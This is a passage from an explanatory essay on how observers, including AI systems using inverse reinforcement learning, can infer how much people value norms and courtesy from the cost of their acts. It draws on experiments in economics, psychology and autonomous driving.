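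Andreoni and Miller also gave their last 34 subjects five decisions in which the division of tokens was fixed and the subject chose only how much each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. In one, the subject held 10 tokens and the other person 130, so at full value they would get $1 and $13. Seven of the 34 chose a lower value, even though it cost them money. When the subject held the 130 tokens, only one did. Andreoni and Miller interpret this as jealousy, but the price also differed. Taking a dollar from the other person cost the subject about 8 cents in the first case and $13 in the second, and very few people would pay $13 to do that, whatever they felt about the inequality.

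Preferences measured this way predict behavior in other situations to some extent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating. Andreoni and Miller used their measurements to predict that people in an earlier experiment with this game would cooperate 6 to 22 percent of the time, and the actual figure was 20 percent. For experiments where people paid into a shared fund, the predictions were roughly right for the first round but too high for the last. At a price of 1, Andreoni and Miller's subjects gave away 23 percent, while subjects in two studies with stricter anonymity gave 9 and 15 percent. The weight that Andreoni and Miller measured therefore probably includes some concern about what the experimenters would think.

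### Everyday acts as a price list

Psychologists who study attitudes often can't set prices, but they can compare acts that differ in how hard they are to do. In 1963, Donald Campbell proposed that the strength of a person's attitude shows in the obstacles they will overcome for it. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, compare this approach to a math test with increasingly difficult questions. Someone who wants to protect the environment may say that humans cause climate change, recycle cardboard and, if they are committed enough, give up meat. In Campbell's strict version, anyone who performs a costly act also performs all the cheaper ones. Later researchers relaxed this by using the Rasch model, which deals in probabilities. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries* (2022), which applies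 it to surveys of almost 28,000 people, gives the equation as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − δ

Here *p* is the probability that a person acts, θ is the strength of their attitude and δ is the cost of the act. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when *p* is 50 percent, positive above that and negative below. This is the logit choice model again, with *b* set to 1, θ in place of the weight *w*, and δ in place of *c*.

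Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014) illustrate the model with organ donation in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*. About 90 percent of people are donors in societies that register everyone who doesn't opt out, and about 10 percent are donors where people have to opt in. Kaiser and colleagues would expect about 30 percent to agree if everyone had to send in an answer. The table converts these rates to log-odds and adds the rates the model implies for someone whose attitude is two units more favorable than average.

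| Rule | Share who become donors | Log-odds | Same rule, attitude two units higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 90% | 2.20 | 98.5% |
| Mandatory choice | 30% | −0.85 | 76% |
| Opt-in | 10% | −2.20 | 45% |

If attitudes are the same under all three rules, and one average person can stand in for each society, replacing opt-out with a mandatory choice makes becoming a donor about 3.0 units harder. Moving from a mandatory choice to opt-in adds another 1.35. The more favorable person is 46 percentage points more likely than the average person to be a donor when everyone must choose, but only 8.5 points more likely under opt-out. A donor register in an opt-out country is therefore weak evidence of who feels strongly about donation.

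Smaller changes can also show how strong a preference is. Kaiser and colleagues describe a heating experiment in OECD offices, where the usual temperature was 20 °C. Employees accepted a default of 19 °C, but most resisted 18 or 17 °C. Researchers would have learned little about how much warmth mattered to the employees from the 19 °C default alone.

Andreoni and Miller set the price of giving in their experiment with tokens, so they knew what it was. Users of the Rasch model have to estimate an act's cost from how many people perform it. These rates determine only the difference between attitude and cost, so adding 3 to both would leave every prediction unchanged. Kaiser and colleagues accept that neither quantity has an absolute meaning. But this makes the method hard to apply to a norm that almost everyone follows, because the model will give the act a low cost whether it is easy or people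 attach special importance to it.

For example, Kaiser and colleagues report that 2 percent of drivers in Eindhoven turned off their engines at red lights, compared with 12 to 15 percent in two German cities and 41 percent in Zürich. They looked for differences in how easy this was. Dutch traffic lights didn't turn yellow before green, so drivers had no warning to restart their engines. Zürich had signs reminding drivers to turn their engines off. These explanations are plausible, but a stronger norm in Zürich could have produced the same figures.

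Social pressure is a further complication because it counts as a cost in the Campbell paradigm, but other people's reactions are also part of what makes a standard a norm. Kaiser and Wilson list breaking a social norm among the costs an act can carry, and Kaiser and colleagues include the stigma of departing from a default that seems to have majority support. Switching to opt-out could make it easier to become a donor, strengthen the norm of donating, or both, and donation rates alone can't separate these effects.

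Critics, including Campbell himself, also worried that the method was circular, since it infers an attitude from what people do and then uses the attitude to explain what they do. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of acts or statements and use it to predict a different set. In support of the basic idea, Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, found in two field studies with 396 and 252 participants that people who took more demanding actions also professed stronger attitudes.

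### Do attitudes matter most when acting is cheap?

In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) propose the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that environmental concern affects behavior mainly when acting on it takes little money or effort. A survey of 2,307 people in Germany supported it. The hypothesis seems to contradict the claim that low-cost compliance reveals little, because if it is right, low-cost acts should be the best evidence of people's attitudes.

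*When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior* (Wyss, Knoch and Berger, 2022) tested the hypothesis with real money and real emissions. Each of the 1,536 participants made 25 choices between a bonus that came with carbon emissions and an option with no bonus and no emissions. In most sessions the bonus ranged from 20 cents to a dollar, and the emissions from zero to about 20 pounds of carbon dioxide. The researchers bought and retired European emission permits according to what people chose. Environmental attitudes predicted choices at every bonus level, but much more weakly when the bonus was large.

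*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, also found that attitudes predict behavior less well when the behavior seems difficult. Quantitative Social Research's *The Low-Cost-Hypothesis and the Support for a City Toll* (2020) reports that Fabian Thiel found the expected pattern in survey data on a toll for driving into a city. The meta-analysis found that social pressure also weakens the link between attitudes and behavior. This matters especially for norms, because people who expect a scolding may comply whatever they privately think.

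The contradiction largely disappears once we consider how easy the acts were. In Wyss and colleagues' experiment, a person with average attitudes gave up the bonus in only about a quarter of the choices. The clean option usually cost people more than it was worth to them, so a smaller bonus brought the cost closer to the weight they gave that option. The donation example follows the same pattern. Moving from opt-in to a mandatory choice makes donating easier, and the gap between the average person and the more favorable one grows from 35 points to 46. Moving to opt-out makes it easier still, and the gap shrinks to 8.5. The low-cost hypothesis describes the first step, while a norm that everyone finds easy to follow is more like opt-out.

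This doesn't explain everything Wyss and colleagues found. They analyzed log-odds, and on that scale the Rasch model predicts that attitudes have the same effect at every cost, but the effect still shrank as the bonus grew. One possible reason is that people differ in how much they need the money, and these differences matter more when the bonus is larger. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone would then misread some people's choices as evidence about their attitudes.

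Attitudes also had more influence when more emissions were at stake. Wyss and colleagues estimate that each additional point on a five-point attitude scale multiplied the odds of giving up the bonus by 1.35 when the emissions were zero and by roughly 4 when they were highest. If norms work similarly, a weight inferred from harmless violations would be too low for harmful ones. Attitudes did not predict choices among people whose self-control was about one standard deviation below average, so a person who takes the money may still care about the climate.

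Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, disagree with the low-cost hypothesis. They combined five surveys with 3,338 participants and found that environmental attitudes and behavior had a correlation of 0.54, regardless of how demanding the behavior was. But they excluded behaviors that more than 95 percent or fewer than 5 percent of people perform. The correlation was weaker at those extremes, which they think probably has a methodological cause.

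A good statistical argument supports their view. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve, and everyone above a threshold acts while no one below it does. Attitudes then determine behavior completely, but the correlation between the two is only 0.80 if half of people act, 0.47 if 95 percent do, and 0.27 if 99 percent do. So when nearly everyone does something, its weak correlation with attitudes is no evidence that people have stopped acting on their attitudes.

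An AI system learning norms has the same problem, though, even if the problem is methodological. At a rack beside the exit, diners who give the tray norm a weight of 5 return their trays 99 percent of the time, which would put the behavior in the range that Kaiser and Schultz left out. Attitudes may matter as much there as anywhere else, but the system can learn only from the very few people who behave differently from the rest. The correlation of 0.54 gives some reason to trust behavior as evidence of attitudes over a wide range of difficulty, but not for norms that nearly everyone follows.

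Recycling and gifts to strangers aren't always matters of norms, but compliance with norms seems to respond to price in a similar way. In *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, Morris and Cushman (2018) argue that compliance obeys the law of demand: people comply less when complying requires them to give up more. They draw on studies that include Andreoni and Miller's and experiments on the demand for punishing others.

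Morris and Cushman also point out a weakness in many experiments on cooperation and generosity. An experimenter may find that people give more when some condition changes, such as the time they have to decide, but a norm need not be the reason they give more. Ideally, the experimenter would also vary whether the norm is present and check that the effect appears only when it is. Morris and Cushman say that researchers have often not yet run such experiments. Experiments that vary prices have the same problem. Andreoni and Miller's subjects gave less when giving cost more, but kind people would do the same in a place with no norm of sharing. To find the weight of the norm, an observer would also need to know how much the same people would have given without it.

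## Do people read values from the cost of an act?

Economists can set the price of an act, but people in everyday life have to estimate, from what they see, how much someone gives up by acting and how much that person must care to do it anyway. They begin to do this before they can talk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants animations in which a circle moved toward a square or a triangle and a barrier dropped in its way. To reach the square, the circle jumped a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. The infants then saw the circle on level ground, equally far from both shapes, and watched it go to one of them.

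Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These infants looked longer when the circle chose the square, so they seem to have expected it to prefer the triangle.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time if it chose the square | Looking time if it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s |

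The circle reached the two shapes equally often and turned back from them equally often. It made the same sounds for both, and its jumps all took the same time. An infant who only counted visits or noticed how long they lasted would have had no reason to expect either choice. The ramps and gaps ruled out simpler cues, such as the height of the jump. Before the gap trials, the infants watched a ball roll off each edge and shatter, so they could see that falling was dangerous. Looking times varied widely (the standard deviation was about 14 seconds), but the difference had the same direction in all three experiments. Liu and colleagues had predicted that direction for the second and third.

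They explain the results with a simple model of how an agent chooses:

U = R − C

Here *R* is the reward of reaching a goal, *C* is the cost of getting there, and the agent usually takes the action with the higher utility *U*. If the triangle is worth 5 and costs 3 to reach, and the square is worth 1 and costs 2, the utilities are 2 and −1, and the circle will probably go to the triangle. An observer who sees only the action, *A*, can work backward with Bayes' rule:

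P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) · P(R, C)

A combination of reward and cost is more believable the more likely it makes the observed action and the more plausible it was to begin with. Bayesian IRL makes the same inference. For a norm, the reward *R* and cost *C* correspond to the weight *w* and the compliance cost *c*. Liu and colleagues also tried models that tracked only costs, only rewards, or particular cues to either, but only the full model accounted for all their findings and those of earlier infant studies.

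The infants also saw the circle refuse to jump, which is evidence that someone watching people return trays usually lacks. The jumps alone showed only that the triangle was worth at least a medium barrier to the circle and the square at least a low one, so the square could still have been worth more. The refusals set upper limits, and without them it wouldn't be clear that the triangle was worth more.

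Liu and colleagues left open whether infants also understand costs that involve no physical effort, such as risk. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), Liu, Pepe and colleagues later reported that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

### How adults do it with money

In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) tested whether adults can make this inference from very little evidence. Across two studies, 200 participants saw a partner make two choices between money for himself and money for the participant, then predicted five more. The participants knew that the partners were computer-generated and the money was imaginary.

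For example, a partner might let the participant have $31 when he could have taken $12, and let the participant have $92 when he could have taken $2. If he is consistent, the first choice shows that he values a dollar for the participant at more than 39 cents. The second choice alone would show only that the figure was above 2 cents. Neither choice shows whether he would give up $27 so that the participant could have $30, because he would do that only if he valued the participant's dollar at 90 cents or more. Participants estimated the probability that a partner would make such a choice, and their estimates closely matched those of a statistically ideal observer who had seen the same two choices.

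The participants knew exactly what each choice cost their partner, which is rare outside a laboratory. *When giving more makes you look worse* (Horner, Btesh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 129 people judged how much a giver cared about them. Sometimes they couldn't see whether the giver had started with $20 or $100, and then they rated a gift of $25 lower than one of $20. A gift of $20 might be everything the giver had, but someone who gives $25 must have started with $100 and kept three quarters of it. When participants could see the starting sum, larger gifts always earned higher ratings.

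The average ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of a Bayesian model, although participants gave too little weight to the odds. They treated a 20 percent chance of a $100 start as if it were about 41 percent, and an 80 percent chance as about 61 percent. Still, they based their ratings on what the gift cost the giver, and they revised their estimate of that cost when they could infer it from the gift. An observer of a norm often has to estimate the cost of following it in the same way. A shop assistant's smile might take real effort at the end of a long shift or none at all, and it looks the same to the customer.

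### Credit for good deeds

If people judge others by what they give up, they should give less credit for good deeds that require little sacrifice, however much good those deeds do. Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, tested sacrifice and benefit separately by describing donors who gave $20, $200 or $2,000 to cure blindness in either one child or ten. Each tenfold increase in the donation raised praise by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Helping ten times as many children made no reliable difference to praise.

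*Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* (Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson, 2020) found something similar with a doctor who volunteers in the poor areas of Rio de Janeiro. In one version she lives in luxury when she isn't working and saves 40 lives a year, and in another she shares the hardships of the area and saves five. Americans rated the first doctor 3.6 on average and the second 4.2, on a scale from −2 to 5. A smaller Swedish sample, given slightly different numbers of lives, showed only a weak difference.

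People also consider an act's results, not only its cost, even when they judge how warm a helper is. Kawamura, Ohtsubo and Kusumi, in *Effects of Cost and Benefit of Prosocial Behavior on Reputation*, asked 274 people in Japan to rate helpers on a seven-point scale. In one example, the helper spent either many hours or a few minutes advising a colleague, and the advice either helped or missed the point. A higher cost raised ratings of the helper's warmth by 0.39 points, and a larger benefit raised them by 0.47. The larger benefit also raised ratings of the helper's competence by 2.3 points, while the cost had no reliable effect on them.

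The effect of cost in this study may look small partly because participants rated the cost of even the low-cost acts at more than 5 out of 7. Spending a few minutes with an unhappy colleague is a real favor, so the study provides little evidence about acts as easy as holding a door.

*How Much Is Enough?* (Berry and Lucas, 2022) covers a wider range of effort, from handing a stranger the wallet she just dropped to spending days tracking down the owner of a lost one. In four studies with 1,658 participants, judgments of a helper's character improved with effort up to a point and then leveled off. Berry and Lucas attribute this partly to two kinds of norm. Participants judged helpers more favorably for doing more than people usually do, but less favorably for doing more than people think one should.

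Some leveling off would occur even without those norms. Suppose an observer uses the logit model to judge whether a diner gives the tray norm a weight of 5 or 2. One returned tray favors 5 by 1.13 to 1 if the cost is 0 and by about 10 to 1 if the cost is 5. At a cost of 10 the ratio is about 20 to 1, and it stays there at higher costs. Returning the tray at those costs would be a mistake for either kind of diner, and the observer learns little more from a larger mistake.

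### Blame for refusing an easy one

A refusal to help, by contrast, reveals more about someone's values when helping would have taken little effort. *Not So Innocent* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2015) found that toddlers generally prefer people who can do a task with less effort. When two people both refused to help, the toddlers still preferred the more competent one but thought the less competent one was nicer. The more competent person could have helped easily, so refusing suggested a lack of goodwill, whereas the other may have refused because helping was hard.

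Adults' anger follows the same logic in the experiment by Quillien and colleagues. Every selfish partner took a total of $60 and deprived the participant of $35. One caused that loss by taking $1 instead of letting the participant have the $35, which shows that he values the participant's dollar at less than 3 cents. Another was ungenerous only when generosity would have cost him a lot. Participants were angrier at partners whose choices implied a lower value for them, even though they always lost the same amount.

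The partner who let the participant have $92 when he could have taken $2 showed that he valued a dollar for the participant at more than 2 cents of his own money, as nearly everyone does. The selfish $1 choice, by contrast, shows a value below 3 cents, which hardly anyone who cares about the participant would have.

People can also react strongly to acts that do almost no material harm. *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011) begins with John Thain, the head of the bank Merrill Lynch, who spent $28,000 of company money on office curtains while cutting thousands of jobs. The curtains caused more public anger than his pay of $83.1 million a year. Tannenbaum and colleagues explain this with a *person-centered* theory of moral judgment, in which people judge whether an act was wrong and also use it to work out what kind of person did it.

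In one of their experiments, 81 adults compared two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year. The other wanted $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000, which was either cash, a marble table, or a marble table with the candidate's portrait carved into it. Participants preferred the cheaper candidate when the bonus was cash, but when it was a plain table they preferred the one who cost almost a million dollars more. That preference was stronger when the table had the portrait.

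The table cost the company no more than the cash did, and a candidate who cared about appearing responsible could have asked for the cash without losing money. Participants thought the request for a table revealed more about the candidate than the other candidate's request for a high salary did. They didn't think this about the request for a cash bonus. But these ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on how participants evaluated the candidates. Some participants may have disliked vanity or found a carved table ridiculous.

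Tannenbaum and colleagues also showed that people can judge one act less wrong than another and still think worse of the person who did it. They described two men who learn that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. One beats his girlfriend, and the other beats his girlfriend's cat. Most of the 68 students who compared the men thought that beating the woman was more immoral but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. The pattern held when a separate group of 273 adults each judged only one of the men. People therefore partly separate the harm an act does from what it reveals about the person, so a learner that treats blame as a measure of harm will sometimes get the harm wrong.

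### When an act tells people apart

The same idea can explain why people get little credit for easy good deeds and so much blame for refusing to do them. An act is evidence of someone's character if people of different character would act differently. Suppose that 99 percent of considerate people and 95 percent of selfish people would hand a stranger the wallet she has just dropped, and that 30 percent of considerate people and 3 percent of selfish people would spend days finding the owner of a lost wallet. The table uses these made-up figures to show what an observer should conclude.

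| Good deed | Considerate people who do it | Selfish people who do it | Doing it favors "considerate" by | Not doing it favors "selfish" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a dropped wallet | 99% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Searching for days for the owner | 30% | 3% | 10 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

For the easy deed, refusing is much more informative than helping, just as one forgotten tray outweighs many returned ones when returning a tray is easy. Helping is more informative for the hard deed, because someone who searches for days is probably considerate, but someone who doesn't may be considerate too. If this explanation is right, people don't simply give more weight to bad behavior than to good. Erlandsson and colleagues describe as robust the finding that a few bad acts can ruin a reputation that takes many good ones to build. One reason for this may be that most of the good things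 people see each other do are easy.

Rarity alone doesn't make an act informative about character, because an act can be equally rare among considerate and selfish people. A check by Tannenbaum and colleagues fits this. Their students thought that beating a cat was less common than beating a girlfriend, but those who thought it especially rare didn't judge the man's character any more harshly.

Johnson's second study tested the explanation more directly. If people care about a donation's size because it reveals character, it should matter less when they already know the donor's character. Johnson described the same donations but added that the donor was, for example, a receptionist who earns about $31,000 a year and gives away about 30 percent of it. Donation size no longer reliably affected ratings of character, and a tenfold larger donation raised praise by 0.25 points instead of 0.4. Praise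 still depended somewhat on sacrifice, so people can't be praising only evidence of character.

Norms make good behavior expected, which makes it less informative. *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (Anderson et al., 2024) gives the example of an engineer who saves someone's life. People are more likely to think the engineer went beyond the call of duty than to think so of a rescuer whose profession includes a duty to save lives. Someone who follows a well-established norm does what nearly anyone would do, so observers learn little about that person and have little reason to praise them. A learner that used praise to learn what people care about would therefore miss many of the norms people take most for granted.

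### A shared norm or a personal taste?

In all of these studies, the observers already knew what counted as good behavior and had to judge a person. A newcomer who doesn't know the norms has to work them out while also judging the person. If a diner leaves his tray on the table, he may be inconsiderate, or there may be no norm about trays.

Tan and Ong asked 200 people in the United States to judge two such scenes. In one, Bailey eats at a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind, unaware that Casey is watching. Casey can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street while Darcy watches. Tan and Ong chose norms that were common but not universal so that people could change their minds.

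They divided the participants among five sets of questions for each scene. About 50 people judged how likely a norm was after seeing what happened. The others gave estimates used to make a prediction, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. In both scenes, people thought a norm was less likely after seeing someone violate it, but their estimate rose again if the onlooker objected. They also lowered their estimate of how much Bailey wanted to return the tray, so they attributed the violation partly to what Bailey wanted and partly to the absence of a norm.

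Tan and Ong think this happens because people see a norm as affecting everyone in a place, while tastes vary from person to person. They compared several models of this idea with participants' judgments. A model in which norms influence both what people want and what they do had an average correlation of 0.94. Without norms, the average fell to about 0.86, and without desires to about 0.42. The evidence that people take norms into account comes mainly from the littering scene, because in the tray scene a model with desires alone did as well as the full model.

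A calculation shows why it helps to watch several people. Suppose the rack is at the far end of the room. If there is a norm, 90 percent of diners always return their trays. If there isn't, 30 percent always do because they like a tidy table. One returned tray favors a norm by 3 to 1. Nine more from the same diner add nothing, because someone who likes tidy tables would return those too. But if ten different diners each return a tray, that favors a norm by about 59,000 to 1, because without one, it's very unlikely that all ten would happen to like tidy tables.

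This works much less well when the act is easy, because most people may do it whether or not there is a norm. Suppose the rack is beside the exit, and 98 percent of diners would use it if there were a norm and 80 percent if there weren't. Ten trays returned by ten different people now favor a norm by less than 8 to 1, and a single abandoned tray more than cancels that by favoring the absence of a norm by 10 to 1. When an act is easy, it can therefore be hard to learn that a norm exists, as well as how much people care about it.

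Tan and Ong's experiment can't show how much people learn from compliance. Many participants were certain that the norms existed before they saw anyone act, so a further rise in their belief was harder to detect than a fall. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a norm and then gets 3 to 1 evidence for it becomes 98 percent sure. Evidence of the same strength against it would bring them down to 86 percent, a change more than twice as large. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where participants have no idea what the norms might be.

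People also infer what others approve of from what is common. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024, *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*) told people how common or uncommon various behaviors were. In response, participants changed their beliefs about what others approve of, and their own moral beliefs. This inference is often sensible, but it can go wrong when a behavior is common because it is easy. For example, nearly everyone at a train station may take the escalator, but nobody would mind if a newcomer took the stairs.

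## What does this mean for learning courtesy?

Most everyday courtesies, such as stepping aside on a sidewalk or letting someone finish a sentence, take a few seconds at most. If people reveal little by following norms that take little effort, courtesy should be hard to measure. Psychologists have closely studied one kind, *social mindfulness*, which means considering what other people may want before making a choice that affects what is left for them.

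*Social mindfulness and prosociality vary across the globe* (Van Doesum, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) describes two colleagues, Alex and Mary, who both want red wine at an office party. The table has several glasses of Cabernet Sauvignon and one of Merlot. Mary chooses first and takes a Cabernet so that Alex can still have either.

Their experiment had the same structure. The 8,354 participants, mostly students from 31 countries and regions, saw pictures of three or four products, one different from the rest, such as a red apple beside two green ones. They picked one, imagining that a stranger would choose next. Taking a green apple counted as mindful because it left the stranger both colors. Over 12 trials, the average share of mindful choices ranged from 46.2 percent in Indonesia to 72.0 percent in Japan.

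Someone who picked at random would leave the stranger a choice two times in three with three products and three times in four with four, and so would average between 67 and 75 percent. Seven of the 31 averages fall in that range, and the other 24 are below it. A likely explanation for the low averages is that people are drawn to the item that is different, so they give up a little by leaving it for someone else. An observer who used random picking as the norm-blind baseline would instead have to conclude that people in most of these places go out of their way to leave strangers without a choice.

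Each mindful choice is also weaker evidence of consideration because a random picker can make the same choice by chance. Suppose a considerate person takes one of the identical items 90 percent of the time. With three products, one such choice favors a considerate person over a random picker by 1.35 to 1, and it takes ten in a row to reach 20 to 1. With four products it takes 17, which is more choices than the test contains.

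### What people take when nobody is waiting

Van Doesum, Karremans and colleagues (2018) measured the norm-blind baseline directly in *Social mindfulness in the real world*. They asked 116 people at two Dutch institutions to fill in a questionnaire and let them choose from three pens, two of one color and one of another. For some participants, nobody else was there to choose, while for others a stranger secretly working with the researchers sat nearby and chose next.

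When nobody was waiting, 53 percent took a pen of the common color. When the stranger was waiting, 78 percent did, or 82 percent if the stranger had just mentioned a disturbing phone call. On the log-odds scale, the stranger's presence added about 1.2 to the appeal of the common color. An observer who compared the 78 percent with random picking would have estimated only 0.6. The estimate of 1.2 is still rough because each group had about 40 people, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.2.

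In a second experiment with 188 people, 60 percent took the common color when the next person was unspecified, and 76 percent did when that person was present. An AI system that learned from anonymous online choices might therefore infer a lower weight for courtesy than one that watched people interact face to face.

Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, found even lower rates in two studies where students only imagined the choice. In the second study, students also rated how torn they had felt on a nine-point scale, averaging 3.2 after mindful choices and 2.5 after selfish ones. The sacrifice was small, and an observer who saw only which apple a student took would not have known about it.

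| Setting | Left the next person a choice | Random picking |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined stranger, 31 countries and regions | 46–72% | 67–75% |
| Imagined stranger, Simão and Mata | 41% and 36% | 67% |
| Real pens, nobody waiting (common color taken) | 53% | 67% |
| Real pens, stranger waiting | 78% and 82% | 67% |
| Real pens, unspecified next person | 60% | 67% |
| Real pens, next person present | 76% | 67% |

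Selfish choices are harder to interpret here than abandoned trays. Social mindfulness takes skill as well as willingness, and someone who takes the only red apple may not have thought about the next person. Suppose people overlook the next person one time in five and, when they do, choose as the pen-takers did when nobody was waiting. Then one violation at a cost of 0 favors a weight of 2 over a weight of 5 by only about 2 to 1, instead of 18 to 1.

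The 12 trials also reveal little about any one person. If someone's true rate of mindful choices is 65 percent, their score has a standard error of about 14 points, more than half the gap between Indonesia and Japan. This may partly explain why individual scores in the international study correlated at only 0.25 with how generously the same people divided hypothetical money. The correlation was 0.68 for country averages, which are less noisy.

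Van Doesum and colleagues also compared the averages with national statistics. Scores were higher in countries with a higher GDP per person (a correlation of 0.46) and lower in more religious ones (−0.42). The strongest link was with a country's performance on environmental protection (0.60), and only this link remained when they considered all the statistics together. They caution that this doesn't establish a cause.

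### Courtesy as a cost to another driver

Driving provides better data in some ways, because drivers constantly trade their own time and comfort against other people's, and cameras can record everyone involved. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, made an early attempt to learn courtesy from such data by IRL. They assume that a driver minimizes a total cost:

C = C_self + λ · C_court

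The first part, C_self, covers the driver's own concerns, such as speed, comfort, safety and reaching the right lane. The courtesy term, C_court, is the extra cost that the driver imposes on someone else, and λ is its weight:

C_court = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the default case)

For example, suppose cutting in closely costs a driver 2 and makes the driver behind brake, which raises that driver's cost from a default of 1 to 4. Waiting for a larger gap costs the first driver 5 and leaves the other at 1. Cutting in then has a total cost of 2 + 3λ and waiting has a total cost of 5, so the first driver waits if λ is greater than 1. λ is an exchange rate between one's own losses and another person's, like the relative price of giving in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. The formula doesn't reward making the other driver better off than in the default case.

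Sun and colleagues used 153 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They fitted the weights to 100 of them, once with the courtesy term and once without. As in the logit model, they assumed that drivers are more likely to take a path the better it scores on the weighted terms. They used both versions to reproduce the other 53 lane changes. The version with the courtesy term came closer to the paths people had driven and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues call the difference significant but show its size only in graphs. They note that an extra term should improve the fit to the training data in any case, so the result for the 53 new lane changes is the better test.

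The fitted weights are a reason for caution, because they show that what drivers seem to care about depends heavily on which concerns the researchers include. With the weight on reaching the target lane set to 1 in both versions, adding the courtesy term reduced the weight on keeping to the speed limit from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration from 580 to 67,000. A driver who leaves a wide gap may also want to avoid a rear-end collision, and if the safety feature doesn't capture this well, the weight on courtesy may reflect that concern.

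One advantage of driving over the tray rack is that drivers can be courteous by degrees. Suppose a driver who didn't care about the car behind would leave it a gap of 10 meters, and that widening the gap to *g* meters inconveniences the driver by (*g* − 10)²/2 units. Each extra meter, up to 20, spares the driver behind one unit of inconvenience. A driver with a courtesy weight of λ will leave 10 + λ meters, up to 20, so even a weight of 0.5 adds half a meter to the gap. Beyond 20 meters, more space doesn't help the driver behind, so drivers with weights of 10 and 100 both leave 20 meters and can't be told apart.

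This works only if the observer knows what an indifferent driver would do. If the observer thinks such a driver would leave 12 meters instead of 10, a weight of 3 will look like a weight of 1. Hong and colleagues' warning about small errors in models of continuous choices applies here.

### What the researchers wrote in by hand

In this experiment, IRL estimated how much drivers care about courtesy, but Sun and colleagues supplied the idea of courtesy and its definition when they wrote the courtesy term. An algorithm with only the selfish features could not have represented courtesy, however many lane changes it was trained on.

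The researchers also chose the default case, which can affect who yields. Sun and colleagues considered three defaults: the autonomous car isn't there, it does everything it can to help the human driver, or it continues as before. In one of their simulations, a human driver wants to turn right while an autonomous car approaches from the left. If the default is that the car continues as before, the human would have had to slow down anyway. The car goes first because doing so leaves the human no worse off than in the default. Under either of the other defaults, the human would have turned immediately, so a courteous car slows down to allow the turn.

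In the simulated lane changes, where the human only wants to maintain speed, all three defaults give the same result. Data on highway lane changes may therefore provide little evidence about which default human drivers have in mind, even if the data are good enough to estimate λ.

Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar courtesy term for 134 merges from a ramp onto the same interstate. They included it only for drivers who merged in front of another car, since they expected drivers with the right of way to care less about courtesy. That may be true on average, but their analysis couldn't have shown it to be false. Many people would consider a highway driver who slows down to let someone in more courteous than the driver who merges, but the model could explain the slowing only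 by speed, smoothness, distance and the aim of ending up behind the merging car.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defined courtesy differently, as changing the other driver's plans as little as possible. The study covered 219 pairs of drivers at three roundabouts and estimated how much each driver cared about courtesy, self-interest and "confidence", a preference for making the other driver's behavior predictable. Compared with a model of pure self-interest, its method reduced the squared error of one-second predictions by 19 percent for drivers entering the roundabout and 3 percent for those already in it. These gains come from all three motives together, so they don't measure how much courtesy alone contributed.

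Courtesy was the dominant motive of entering drivers 49 percent of the time at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31 percent at an American one with yield signs, and 14.4 percent at a German one with yield signs. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to traffic rules and culture. But the law requires drivers to stop at a stop sign, and a driver who stops to avoid a fine disturbs traffic as little as one who stops out of consideration. The comparison between countries uses 25 pairs of drivers at one roundabout and 26 at another, so road layout could also explain the difference.

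The researchers counted drivers already in the roundabout as courteous if they sped up to let others in sooner. A driver in a hurry would also speed up, so the researchers were assigning a motive by definition rather than inferring it from the behavior.

Even an accurate estimate of human courtesy may be the wrong target for a machine. Sun and colleagues point out that IRL may model human drivers well without giving the objective an autonomous car should optimize. They suggest that designers could set the courtesy weight λ higher than it is for people, particularly when the car has no passengers.

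### Polite words and considerate acts

Language models have largely solved this problem for polite wording. Their training text is full of apologies, thanks and softened requests, which take writers almost no effort, and the models reproduce these fluently without anyone writing a courtesy term into their objective. A model that copies such phrases where people usually use them will seldom go wrong, even if it hasn't learned how much anyone cares about them.

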